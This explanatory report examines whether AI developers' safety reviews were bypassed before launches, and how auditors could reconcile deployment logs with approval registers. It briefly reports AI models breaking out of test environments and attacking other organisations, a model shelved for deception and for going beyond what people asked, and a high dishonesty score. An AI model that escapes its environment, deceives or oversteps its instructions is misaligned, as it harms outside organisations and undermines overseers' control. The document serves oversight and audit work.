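A case reported in September 2026 resembles these and is better documented than most of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. According to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

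This is good evidence that a release date affected safety decisions. But the employees objected to how OpenAI ran its tests, and nobody has reported that OpenAI launched those models over a reviewer's objection. The harm also came before any launch, so a launch review could not have prevented it.

In the same month, a review did stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release because of what the company considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra later than it might have because it added safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's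 highest risk category, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

So OpenAI's leaders can let test results delay or cancel a launch, but that doesn't mean they would have done so in 2024. By September 2026 the company's models had attacked other organisations and it was under intense public scrutiny, which made caution much easier to justify. After HH, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch, so the earlier failure may have contributed to this caution.

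### Can a review count if it cannot change anything?

Suppose the leaders of Larch, the hypothetical developer, have privately decided to launch a model on 1 June whatever its tests show. The safety panel reviews the model diligently in May and writes a forty-page report. The review makes nobody safer, because Larch would have launched the same model on the same day without it. On this view, the launch effectively bypassed review, and this is perhaps worse than openly skipping it, since Larch can now tell customers that its safety panel reviewed the model.

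This is right about what makes a review worth having, but it is hard to apply because it depends on what a company would have done after a bad result, which nobody finds out when a model passes. A fixed launch date is some evidence that the result could not matter, and so is telling reviewers they have no say in whether to proceed. By that measure, Bard's review looks close to powerless, unless the reviewers' objections were the reason for its limited release. GPT-4o's review looks better, because OpenAI had at least decided in advance what to do if the tests went badly.

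The argument for letting executives overrule reviewers is that someone has to weigh a product's risks against the reasons for launching it, and the reviewers' job is to assess the risks. Reviewers can be wrong, and if each had a veto, the most cautious one could block any launch. Executives also have to answer for the results to their board and possibly to a court. No law appears to have given staff reviewers a veto over any of these three launches. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, explicitly allows leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

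The same OpenAI framework limits the risks executives can accept. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Executives can therefore launch over reviewers' objections only if they believe the safeguards are good enough. In practice this leaves them a lot of discretion, because they judge what is sufficient.

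Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the model but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That is a fair objection to internal review as a whole, but it applies equally to careful and hurried reviews, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

The reply works only if the executives know which risk they are accepting. For HH they apparently did, at least in outline, so that launch is best described as a bad decision after a real review. For GPT-4o, nobody is known to have overruled a finding, but a week may not have been enough time to produce one. For Bard, the reply fails if Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation and nobody told the senior leaders about it, because they could not have weighed an objection they didn't know about. Even then, "bypass" would be the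 wrong word, because Google would still have decided to launch.

Overruling reviewers also affects what they write next time. Bloomberg's sources at Google said managers had told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of new AI tools, and some thought speaking up had become futile. Reviewers who expect to lose may stop objecting, or soften their objections until they read like minor reservations. A review file with no dissent could then mean either that everyone agreed or that people had given up objecting.

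### What the files would show

Judging the Bard review would require comparing the evaluation the two reviewers submitted, the version Gennai edited, and the copy the senior leaders received. Google presumably wrote the evaluation in its own software, which normally records who changed what and when. The leaders made an informed decision if their copy or a covering email included the recommendation against launching. The edit history would also be a check on Gennai's account, because it would show which assumptions she corrected and which risks she added.

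Written dissents would do most to clarify the HH case. The dated messages in the Slack channel would show whether the testers were discussing HH or an earlier version, how specific they were, and whether anyone involved in the decision had read the messages. The start date of the A/B test would show whether users got the model before Model Behavior had tried it. The reviewers' notes should also identify the system message, or standing instructions, they tested with the model. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. If OpenAI changed that message after testing ended, the testers never reviewed the product that people used.

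The dates matter most for GPT-4o. OpenAI should have a record of when the final version was ready, when each test started and ended, when the Safety Advisory Group received the scorecard and when it answered. A week of testing that left three days for analysis is a very different review from one that ended the night before the launch. The dates should refer to the version that OpenAI released, since counting weeks of work on an earlier one would make the review look less hurried than it was.

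The date on which leaders fixed the launch is useful mainly alongside records of the fallback plan and the final approval. On its own, it would show only that OpenAI had a schedule. If the fallback plan was written down in April and specified what would count as alarming and who could invoke the plan, the tests could have changed what OpenAI launched. If the plan was only discussed, any change would have depended on someone being willing to raise an alarm days before the launch. If the final approval is dated before the tests ended, whoever signed it could not have relied on their results.

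## Does a missing safety report show that a review was skipped?

A missing report does not by itself show that a company skipped a review, because a company can review a model and publish nothing. The missing report can show that the company broke a promise to publish. Conversely, a company can publish a thorough report on a model that it launched too early. Three launches from 2025 are useful test cases. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

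A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. It is often the only evidence of a review that outsiders see, and developers usually publish it on launch day. Much of its content comes from tests that the reviewers needed anyway, so critics reason that a company that had results would publish them.

A missing safety report is weak evidence that a review was skipped. After finishing a review, a company must still remove dangerous or commercially sensitive details, get lawyers to clear the text and decide to make it public. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release, according to TIME. A published report also doesn't show that every required review took place. OpenAI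 published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, months after Microsoft tested the model in India without approval.

### What the companies had promised

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers voluntarily agreed to publish safety reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). That October, Google also accepted a voluntary G7 code of conduct with a similar promise.

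The pledge critics cite most often dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to a common set of commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, publicly report its capabilities and limitations, and explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

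The Seoul text sets no deadline for the report on any particular model. Its only deadline is for each company's safety framework, the policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it must do before release. Companies had to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because the companies promised separately to assess models and to report on them, a missing report is direct evidence only that a company failed to report.

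### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental" and its most capable model yet. Within days it had given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, TIME reported. Google published the first model card on 16 April and replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page version that covered its tests for severe risks.

There is decent evidence that Google tested the model before the launch. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that before the release the company had completed its "assurance evaluations", which people outside the development team carry out. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeated this two weeks later. Google is an interested party, but its statements are specific and nobody has contradicted them.

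It is less certain when Google ran the tests for severe risks. Under its safety framework, the company runs them at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, so not necessarily before each launch. Google wrote in the 9 May version of the card that its Gemini 2.0 results had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. When Google tested 2.5, the model stayed below every such level but triggered an early warning for help with cyberattacks. In April Google had listed these tests among those "held prior to release". It dropped those words from the May version, though that may have been only an edit. If the warning came after 25 March, Google approved the launch without knowing about it and may not have broken any of its own rules.

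Google also says in both versions of the card that the Responsibility and Safety Council of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, looked at the assurance results and "made release decisions". In a report under the G7 code, Google (2025) made the weaker claim that the council's decisions "inform releases". Google gives no date for the decision in any of these documents. The council probably approved the March launch, but it could have met in April.

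Google did worst on publication. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. Their main complaint was that Google had promised to explain outsiders' involvement but would not tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They did not accuse Google of skipping its own review.

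According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the institute had checked Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the launch. Google can argue that it kept its commitments, since under the Seoul text, companies have no deadline for a report and are asked to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But Google took almost five months to answer a simple question about government testing, and the complaint about that was fair.

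### GPT-4.1

OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. Nolan reports that the company declined to publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

The comparison is accurate, but o3 and o4-mini came out only after GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had mixed results against o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already released. In the figures that Google collected for its two model cards, o3-mini scored 79.7 percent on a set of hard science questions and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3. GPT-4.1 did better on a test of software engineering, with 54.6 percent to o3-mini's 49.3. OpenAI's label is therefore most convincing if the frontier includes models that the public could not yet use. But a leading developer nearly always has a better unreleased model, so under that definition it could apply the same label to almost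 anything it releases.

OpenAI evidently tested GPT-4.1 at some point. When the model came to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported its scores on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written prompts but only 0.23 on an academic test, where o3 did better. These scores don't show whether OpenAI had run the tests by 14 April.

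People had already been using GPT-4.1 for two weeks before its official launch on April 14. It was available under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, as Willison noted when OpenAI revealed the name. If OpenAI's rules required a review of GPT-4.1, the decision should have come before Quasar appeared. But people were unlikely to ask OpenAI for a system card for a model it had not yet acknowledged.

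OpenAI has not said publicly who approved either step. It wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category. The group may have made the same finding about GPT-4.1, or someone may have decided that no finding was necessary. A system card would probably have shown which happened, but its absence is as consistent with a proper review as with a skipped one.

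Whether OpenAI broke a promise to publish also depends on how GPT-4.1 is classified. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If GPT-4.1 fell short of that, the commitments did not require OpenAI to publish a report.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and does not seem to have explained the missing card. Willison (2025) pointed out on 10 July that there wasn't one. A week later Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would appear. xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments.

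Researchers at rival companies criticised the launch. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that xAI had released the model "without any documentation of their safety testing", as quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. His complaint was only about the documentation. *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post by someone who had tried the model, reports getting alarming answers without sophisticated tricks and concludes that xAI had probably done little meaningful adversarial testing.

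That argument is stronger than one based on the missing card alone, because it adds evidence of how the model behaved. But Grok 4 would have behaved the same way if xAI had tested it thoroughly, read the bad results and launched it anyway. Outsiders can't tell by talking to the chatbot whether xAI skipped the testing or disregarded the results.

In August xAI published a safety framework and its first model card, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, so TIME's statement on 29 August that Grok 4 still had no safety report seems to have been out of date. The card is evidence that xAI had tested the model by August, but not that it had done so by July. xAI published the finished framework about six months after the Paris summit, so it missed the one clear deadline in the Seoul text, unless an earlier draft counts.

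xAI's next card was more revealing than the missing one had been. Under its new framework, the company was to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, and reported a rate of 71.9 percent, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI wrote in the card that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns for now. On the company's own figures, the launch failed a written release criterion. Yet xAI had evidently considered the result, so this looks more like an overruled test than a skipped review.

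### Who gets to choose the label

Google defended the late card by calling the release experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the company uses experimental releases to collect feedback in a limited way and publishes the card at the production launch, according to TIME. But Google had opened the model to all of its free users, so this was not the kind of small trial for which that policy would be reasonable. In its G7 report, Google described a gradual process, from staff to trusted testers to "a small portion of our user base". The parliamentarians wrote that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense", and asked Google to define deployment that way.

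Google relabeled the same model without changing it, calling it "Experimental" in March and "Preview" in the April card. In May, Google explained in a footnote that the "Preview" in the earlier card was the experimental model. A label can also postpone a report indefinitely. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its published cards, includes none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". Such labels don't prevent a company from publishing a report. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" in February 2025 and published a system card for it.

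According to Google, the label delayed only the public report. Google wrote in the April card that it runs assurance evaluations "for all models". At a company with looser rules, a similar label could also exempt a model from review. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, requires its panel to approve every "production release", a product manager can call the new model a beta and open it to ten million people without the panel ever meeting. Strictly speaking, this would not bypass a required review, because the rule covers only production releases.

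"Not a frontier model" is harder to abuse in one way, since outsiders can check benchmark scores. But whether the label is accurate depends on what the company compares the model with. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the version that a later group of companies signed that September, covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could release one model after another just below its best and owe no report on any of them. A fixed capability threshold, like the ones the DSB used, avoids this problem. It also requires some testing, because nobody can know that a new model falls below the threshold without measuring the model's capabilities. The reviewers, or at least someone with no stake in the launch date, should therefore decide whether a model is below the frontier. It is not known who at Google or OpenAI chose the labels in these cases, though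 a product executive defended Google's.

### The document that would settle it

The dated launch decision, together with the test results the reviewers had seen, would settle each of these cases. If the company thought no review was necessary, a written exemption would do the same.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the relevant record is the council's decision on the version Google released on 25 March. Its date would show whether the council approved that version before release, and the attached results would show whether the council knew about the cyberattack warning. The version matters because Google updated the model on 6 May and repeated only some of its safety tests, relying on the March results for the rest. For GPT-4.1, the decision or exemption would have to be dated before Quasar appeared on OpenRouter, so one dated 13 April would be almost two weeks late.

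An approval dated before Grok 4's July launch would show that xAI had reviewed the model, even if the model's safeguards were poor. If no such approval exists, xAI bypassed a required review only if its internal rules required one at the time. The framework it published in August can't establish what those rules were in July.

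## How could an auditor find a launch that had no approval?

An auditor could find a launch that had no approval by comparing the developer's deployment log with its approval register and listing every launch without a matching approval. Accountants call this kind of check reconciliation. The deployment log is generated by the serving systems and shows which model version answered which users and when. The approval register lists the developer's review decisions, with the date, scope and conditions of each and the people who made it.

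Whether an auditor can find an unapproved launch depends on which list she starts from. If staff launched a model without review, nobody made a decision, so the register has no entry for it. An auditor who picks entries from the register will miss that launch, even if she checks them carefully and finds that the reviews were excellent.

### A rule from accounting

This is a familiar problem in accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, warns that "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables". Receivables are sums that customers owe. Even if an auditor wrote to every customer on the company's list, instead of a sample, and they all confirmed their debts, the auditor might not learn of a customer missing from the list.

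The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, distinguishes a company's claim that its recorded transactions really happened from its claim that its accounts include every transaction they should. For launches, the equivalent claims are that every approval in the register is genuine and that every launch has an approval. Checking the register tests only whether the approvals are genuine.

Government auditors use reconciliation to find former employees who can still log in to an agency's computers. *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing computer systems, tells them to compare a list of active accounts, taken from the system itself, with a list of people who have recently left. An account that nobody closed would not appear in the paperwork for closed accounts.

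### From the log to the register

The auditor first needs a list of launches. A deployment log records individual replies, perhaps billions of them, so she has to group them by model version, feature, type of user and country. She then removes replies to the development team's own accounts and notes the earliest remaining reply in each group. The grouping should follow the developer's review rule. If the rule requires a new decision when a model gains the ability to send emails, switching on that ability for users is a launch, even though the model hasn't changed.

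*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, warns of "portfolio blindness". An auditor can establish that a company controls its flagship product well but miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as a preview build for a partner or a version fine-tuned for one customer. A busy team might also consider these launches too small to submit for review.

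The auditor should write the query that produces the list of launches, or at least watch someone run it. GAO tells auditors to check the settings used to extract any list that management supplies. A query that leaves out traffic labelled "experiment" would miss a test like the one in India.

The auditor then looks for a decision on each launch. Names are unreliable for this, since Microsoft used "Sydney" for several models and GPT-4.1 first appeared as Quasar. A cryptographic hash is more reliable. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If both the log and the register include the model's hash, the auditor can use it to match the launch to its decision.

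The register entry also has to record a decision. An auditor should be wary of one that reads only "safety consulted", because a team can be consulted without giving approval. When OpenAI's staff learned of Sam Altman's plans for a huge chip-making venture, he told a meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to a New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes, Jan Leike, who co-led one of those teams, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

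Next she converts the time of each decision and the time of the first outside use to the same time zone and compares them. Suppose the log uses Greenwich time and shows the first reply at 1 a.m. on 15 March, while the panel in California approved the launch at 7 p.m. on 14 March. The approval came an hour after the first reply, even though it is dated the day before.

Next, the auditor can check whether the launch stayed within the scope of its approval. The approval should cover the version, features, users and countries in the log, and the launch should have kept to any limits the panel set. If the panel allowed a trial with 5,000 people, for example, the auditor can count how many took part.

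Some launches will have no approval decision because someone exempted them from review. GAO lets auditors skip testing a control if the company had no occasion to use it, but only after they corroborate this. An auditor of launches should likewise ask for the written exemption and check its date, the stated reason and whether its author had the authority to grant it.

Finally, the auditor asks the people named in the register whether it correctly records their decisions, the dates and the model versions. They should reply to her directly and in writing, not through the manager who compiled the register. Mira Murati apparently found Altman's account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo unreliable when she checked it with Jason Kwon. But GAO and the PCAOB both consider asking people insufficient on its own, so the auditor should use the answers to supplement the documents.

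### Two hundred launches at Larch

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, made 200 launches last year. The register has one decision for each of 197 launches and none for the other 3, which had no valid exemption either. The auditor doesn't know this and has time to check 25 items by hand.

If the auditor draws her sample of 25 from the register, she will find none of the 3 launches that had no approval, because the register doesn't list them. She would still find none if she checked all 197 entries.

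An auditor who draws 25 launches at random from a log of 200 has about a 33% chance of finding at least one of the 3 that had no approval. She misses all 3 only if they are all among the 175 launches she doesn't draw. The chance of that is 175/200 × 174/199 × 173/198, or about 67%.

Chance of missing all three = 175/200 × 174/199 × 173/198 ≈ 0.668

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.668 ≈ 0.332

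If 3 of 200 launches had no approval, an auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random has about a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of the 3, and about a 1 in 570 chance of finding them all. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, she would need to check 126 launches.

If the auditor matches all 200 launches to the register, she finds all 3 that had no approval, as long as the log is complete. A short program can do most of the matching. GAO says automated tools let auditors test every item instead of a sample. The PCAOB says it can make sense to examine every item when, for example, the procedure can be automated effectively.

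With the complete list, she can also compare dates and scope. She finds 4 launches whose approvals were dated afterward and 2 whose approvals were too narrow. One of the 2 took place in Brazil under an approval that covered only Canada, and the other added image reading to a model that the panel had approved for text. No launch has more than one of these problems, so the total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 exceptions, or 4.5 percent of the year's launches.

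| Problem | Launches | Chance of finding at least one: 25 from the register | Chance of finding at least one: 25 from the log | Found by matching all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 3 | 0% | 33% | 3 |
| Approval after launch | 4 | 42% | 42% | 4 |
| Approval too narrow | 2 | 24% | 23% | 2 |
| Any of these | 9 | 56% | 71% | 9 |

An auditor who samples the approval register and compares each approval with its launch will probably find at least one approval that was late or too narrow. She could then report a real problem and look thorough, even though this method has no chance of finding launches that nobody reviewed.

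Sampling works better for judging how often people follow a routine procedure. GAO tells auditors who use statistical sampling to set a "tolerable rate of deviation", the highest failure rate they would accept without changing their view of the risk. If Larch's auditor set it at 5 percent, 9 exceptions in 200 would be acceptable. That might be reasonable for expense claims, but a launch review is meant to catch the rare dangerous model, which could be one of the 9.

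Ordinary audits often use small samples. For a control that operates once a week, GAO suggests testing between five and nine of the year's 52 cases, alongside other evidence. If one of 52 launches had no approval, a random sample of nine would include it only 17 percent of the time.

An exception is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a bypass, because someone may have mistyped a version number in the register, or the rule may not have covered the launch. Asking about these nine launches is a much better use of the Larch auditor's time than checking 25 chosen at random.

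### How much AI auditors would see

Proposals for auditing AI developers don't always give the auditor system logs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In the "minimalist" version, the reviewer sees material such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, and may interview senior executives. The paper rates system logs as highly confidential and reserves them, along with other technical sources, for a "comprehensive" review.

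A minimalist reviewer at Larch would therefore learn how the company intends to approve launches but have no list of launches to compare with the approvals. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such a review might miss gaps in compliance and provide only limited assurance. They also warn that a mistaken finding of compliance can create a false sense of security.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. A second-level audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors read release checklists and decision records, and could conclude, for example, that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". But Brundage and colleagues say an audit at this level can miss problems in systems the auditors didn't sample. Auditors have continuous access to information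 on all major deployments only at the third level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this might be possible by early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily.

Reconciliation could probably begin sooner, in a second-level audit. The auditor needs version labels, times, countries and types of user, but not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or anyone's conversations. Adding a full match of launches at that level should cost far less than everything else the third level involves. A company determined to deceive its auditors could still do so, but nobody has alleged that either company falsified its serving logs in the disputed launches of 2022 and 2023.

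### Launches that are missing from the log

The auditor also has to test whether the log is complete. She can collect signs of launches from outside the team that runs the servers, such as invoices, press releases and customers' complaints, and look for each launch in the log. Deepa Gupta's forum post about Sydney would have made a good test, because it came from a user who had no stake in Microsoft's records. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable independent source more reliable than evidence that comes only from the company. If any of these launches is missing, the auditor needs to know why before she relies on the log for the rest.

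Launch records are sometimes missing because companies delete old logs to save space or protect users' privacy. An auditor who arrives in December may find nothing from before September. Larch could avoid this by keeping a permanent one-line record of each launch, with the version, features, countries, type of user and time of first outside use, even if it deletes everything else.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking how a company has used its computing power, because unexplained use might reveal a system that the auditors haven't heard about. This should work best for large systems, since a trial with a few thousand people in one country might use too little computing power to stand out.

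One proposal also includes tamper-evident logs at its highest level. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who deletes or changes an entry breaks the chain. This protects well against later edits, but the log won't show a launch on a server that was never connected to it. The auditor therefore also needs a list of the servers that can run the model, from someone who doesn't maintain the log.

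Launches on a partner's servers are the hardest to find. When another company runs the model, the launch appears in that company's logs, so the developer's log could match its register perfectly and still omit the launch, as might have happened with the test in India. To look for such launches, an auditor can list every company that received a copy of the model or permission to use it, and ask each for its own record of first outside use. If a partner has its own approval process, the auditor should match that partner's launches separately, because GAO allows auditors to combine changes from several systems into one population only if the approval process is consistent across them.

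The auditor should get the partner's logs directly from the partner. If the developer passes them on, the PCAOB would have her find out where they came from and test either whether the developer has changed them or its controls over them. Either way, the contract between the two companies has to give her a right to the logs. The developer should settle this before it hands over the model, while it can still refuse to. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no log will cover everyone who uses it, so the auditor has to treat the moment of publication as the launch.

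### Approvals that are wrong

Suppose a launch took place on 5 June and the register shows an approval dated 3 June, but the computer system shows that someone created the entry on 20 June. The explanation may be innocent, such as a secretary who was late writing up a real decision. The auditor can check people's calendars for the meeting and look at the dates of the test results attached to the approval. If those results are dated 12 June, the panel cannot have relied on them on 3 June. The PCAOB requires auditors to do more work when something suggests that a document isn't authentic or that someone has altered it without saying so, though it doesn't expect them to be experts at spotting forgeries.

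A record that misstates what someone decided can be harder to detect. OpenAI's board once voted on a plan to create a for-profit company. Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and how he voted is still disputed. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported, in a passage Zvi quotes, that he voted against it, according to notes from the time. A lawyer for the board said his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent, which the magazine called a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI replied that several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining, and it provided the minutes.

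The published evidence doesn't settle whether Karnofsky voted no or abstained. The minutes can't resolve this because their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are better support for OpenAI, if those employees were in the room. The value of the notes depends on who wrote them and when. Karnofsky may also have spoken against the plan and then agreed to abstain after hearing the lawyer's warning, or someone may have thought he had agreed. His brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, but that is a weak reason to doubt that Karnofsky voted no.

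That vote was not about a model launch, but the same thing could happen on a safety panel. If Larch's panel had to be unanimous and an abstention didn't count against a launch, recording a "no" as an abstention would turn a refusal into an approval. If a majority was enough, the launch would still be approved, but later readers of the file would not know that a reviewer had voted against it. Reconciliation would not catch either error, because the register would contain an approval with the right date and scope.

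An auditor could catch a wrongly recorded vote by asking each member how they voted and, if the answers differed from the minutes, comparing drafts of the minutes. It would be better to prevent the dispute by having members digitally sign their own votes on the day. Nobody could then change a vote without invalidating the signature, and a member couldn't easily deny having cast it.

Some decisions leave no lasting record. If a panel approved launches in disappearing messages, an auditor might have nothing to check, although a copy of Ilya Sutskever's disappearing memo about Altman did survive. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect reviewers to read their messages might move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels, so an audit could make this problem worse.

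Oral reports have a similar weakness. After the investigation that followed Altman's dismissal, directors received oral briefings. Altman told The New Yorker, in another passage quoted by Zvi, that he believed every director who joined after his return had received them. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". A signed attendance list would have shown which directors were briefed.

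The simplest remedy is a rule that no approval counts until it is in the register. Staff can still discuss launches in any channel, but if they launch based on an approval given only in a chat that no longer exists, the launch will appear as an exception because the register has no approval for it.

### When the auditor can't get in

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about access. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach data held by the bank Capital One. They suggest safeguards such as having reviewers read sensitive material on company premises and tracking which files they open. With those safeguards, a developer would find it hard to justify withholding a table of version labels and dates.

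If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as other kinds of auditors do. The inference should be modest, because a refusal doesn't show that a launch bypassed review. But the auditor cannot confirm that every launch had an approval, and her report should say so prominently. It should also say if she saw the developer's own servers but not a partner's.

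An auditor may be reluctant to report that a client launched a model without approval. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors may be too positive about large clients they want to keep. Brundage and colleagues want developers to stop paying their auditors directly. They also propose protected channels and rewards for employees who report hidden problems. An insider can reveal a launch that auditors lacked the access to find, and the public learned about the test in India this way.

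### A lock on the servers

Reconciliation finds an unapproved launch only after people have used the model. If Larch ran it every night, the delay would usually be about a day, but with a yearly audit it could be many months. A technical release lock would prevent the launch, because the serving system would not offer a model to outside users without a valid approval.

Organisations already use a similar control for ordinary software. GAO, for example, checks whether they block the installation of any program that lacks an approved digital signature. For a model, the panel would sign a small file containing the model's hash and the features, users, countries and dates it had approved. When someone tried to open the model to the public, the serving system would check the signature, recalculate the hash and compare the planned launch with the file. If any check failed, the system would block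 the launch.

At Larch, this would have stopped the 3 launches without approval and held back the 4 early ones until the panel had decided. It would have stopped the other 2 only if the panel had written the scope in a form a computer can check. A computer can easily check "Canada only", but not "low-risk business uses".

A lock doesn't check whether the panel did its work properly, and whoever controls the signing key can approve a model that nobody has reviewed. Engineers who control the serving software may also be able to switch the lock off. For a joint panel like the DSB, the lock could require a signature from each company, so neither could launch alone. But the partner would have to install the lock on its own servers, and the developer would have to trust the partner to leave it on.

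Waiting for an approval can be dangerous. If a public model starts to reveal private data on a Saturday night, someone has to be able to change it before the panel can meet. The lock would allow some fixes anyway. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it restored an earlier version, which would need no new decision if its old approval was still valid. But the new standing instructions that OpenAI gave the model that Sunday might have needed a new decision, and a lock with no override could have delayed them.

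GAO's approach to emergency changes is a sensible model for finding unapproved launches. Because these changes often require much broader access than normal, GAO wants organisations to control that access strictly and review its use promptly. Each change should go through the usual testing and approval soon afterwards, and managers should periodically check the emergency log for changes that never received final approval.

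A developer could require that two people authorise each override, that the whole panel be told at once and that the override expire after 48 hours. It could also allow overrides only for making a public model safer or replacing it with a version the panel has already approved. Staff could not then release a new model by treating a product deadline as an emergency. If Larch used its override thirty times in a year, the auditor should suspect that staff had found a way to avoid the panel.

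The auditor can test the lock that blocks unapproved launches by asking an engineer to try to launch a harmless dummy model without an approval. If the system refuses, the lock works on that server on that day. The test is no evidence that the lock was working at any other time, a limit that GAO says applies to observation in general, so the auditor still has to match the year's launches to the register.

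## Does the law now require developers to keep these records?

The law mostly does not require these records. California now makes large AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company's own launch rule can become legally binding. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. But neither state makes developers keep an approval register or a deployment log, the two records an auditor would compare to find an unapproved launch. The European Union comes closer, because developers that have signed its code of practice have agreed to keep track of their key safety decisions.

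### How a company's own rule becomes binding

When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, the rule it broke was part of an arrangement between two companies, and no regulator was responsible for enforcing it. California changed this for the largest developers with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model counts as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

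The developer has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model and how it makes sure that staff follow the process. California doesn't prescribe the approach. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, writes that a safety panel must approve every frontier model before launch, launching one without that approval breaks state law. If Larch writes only that senior leaders consider the safety results, the same launch is probably legal.

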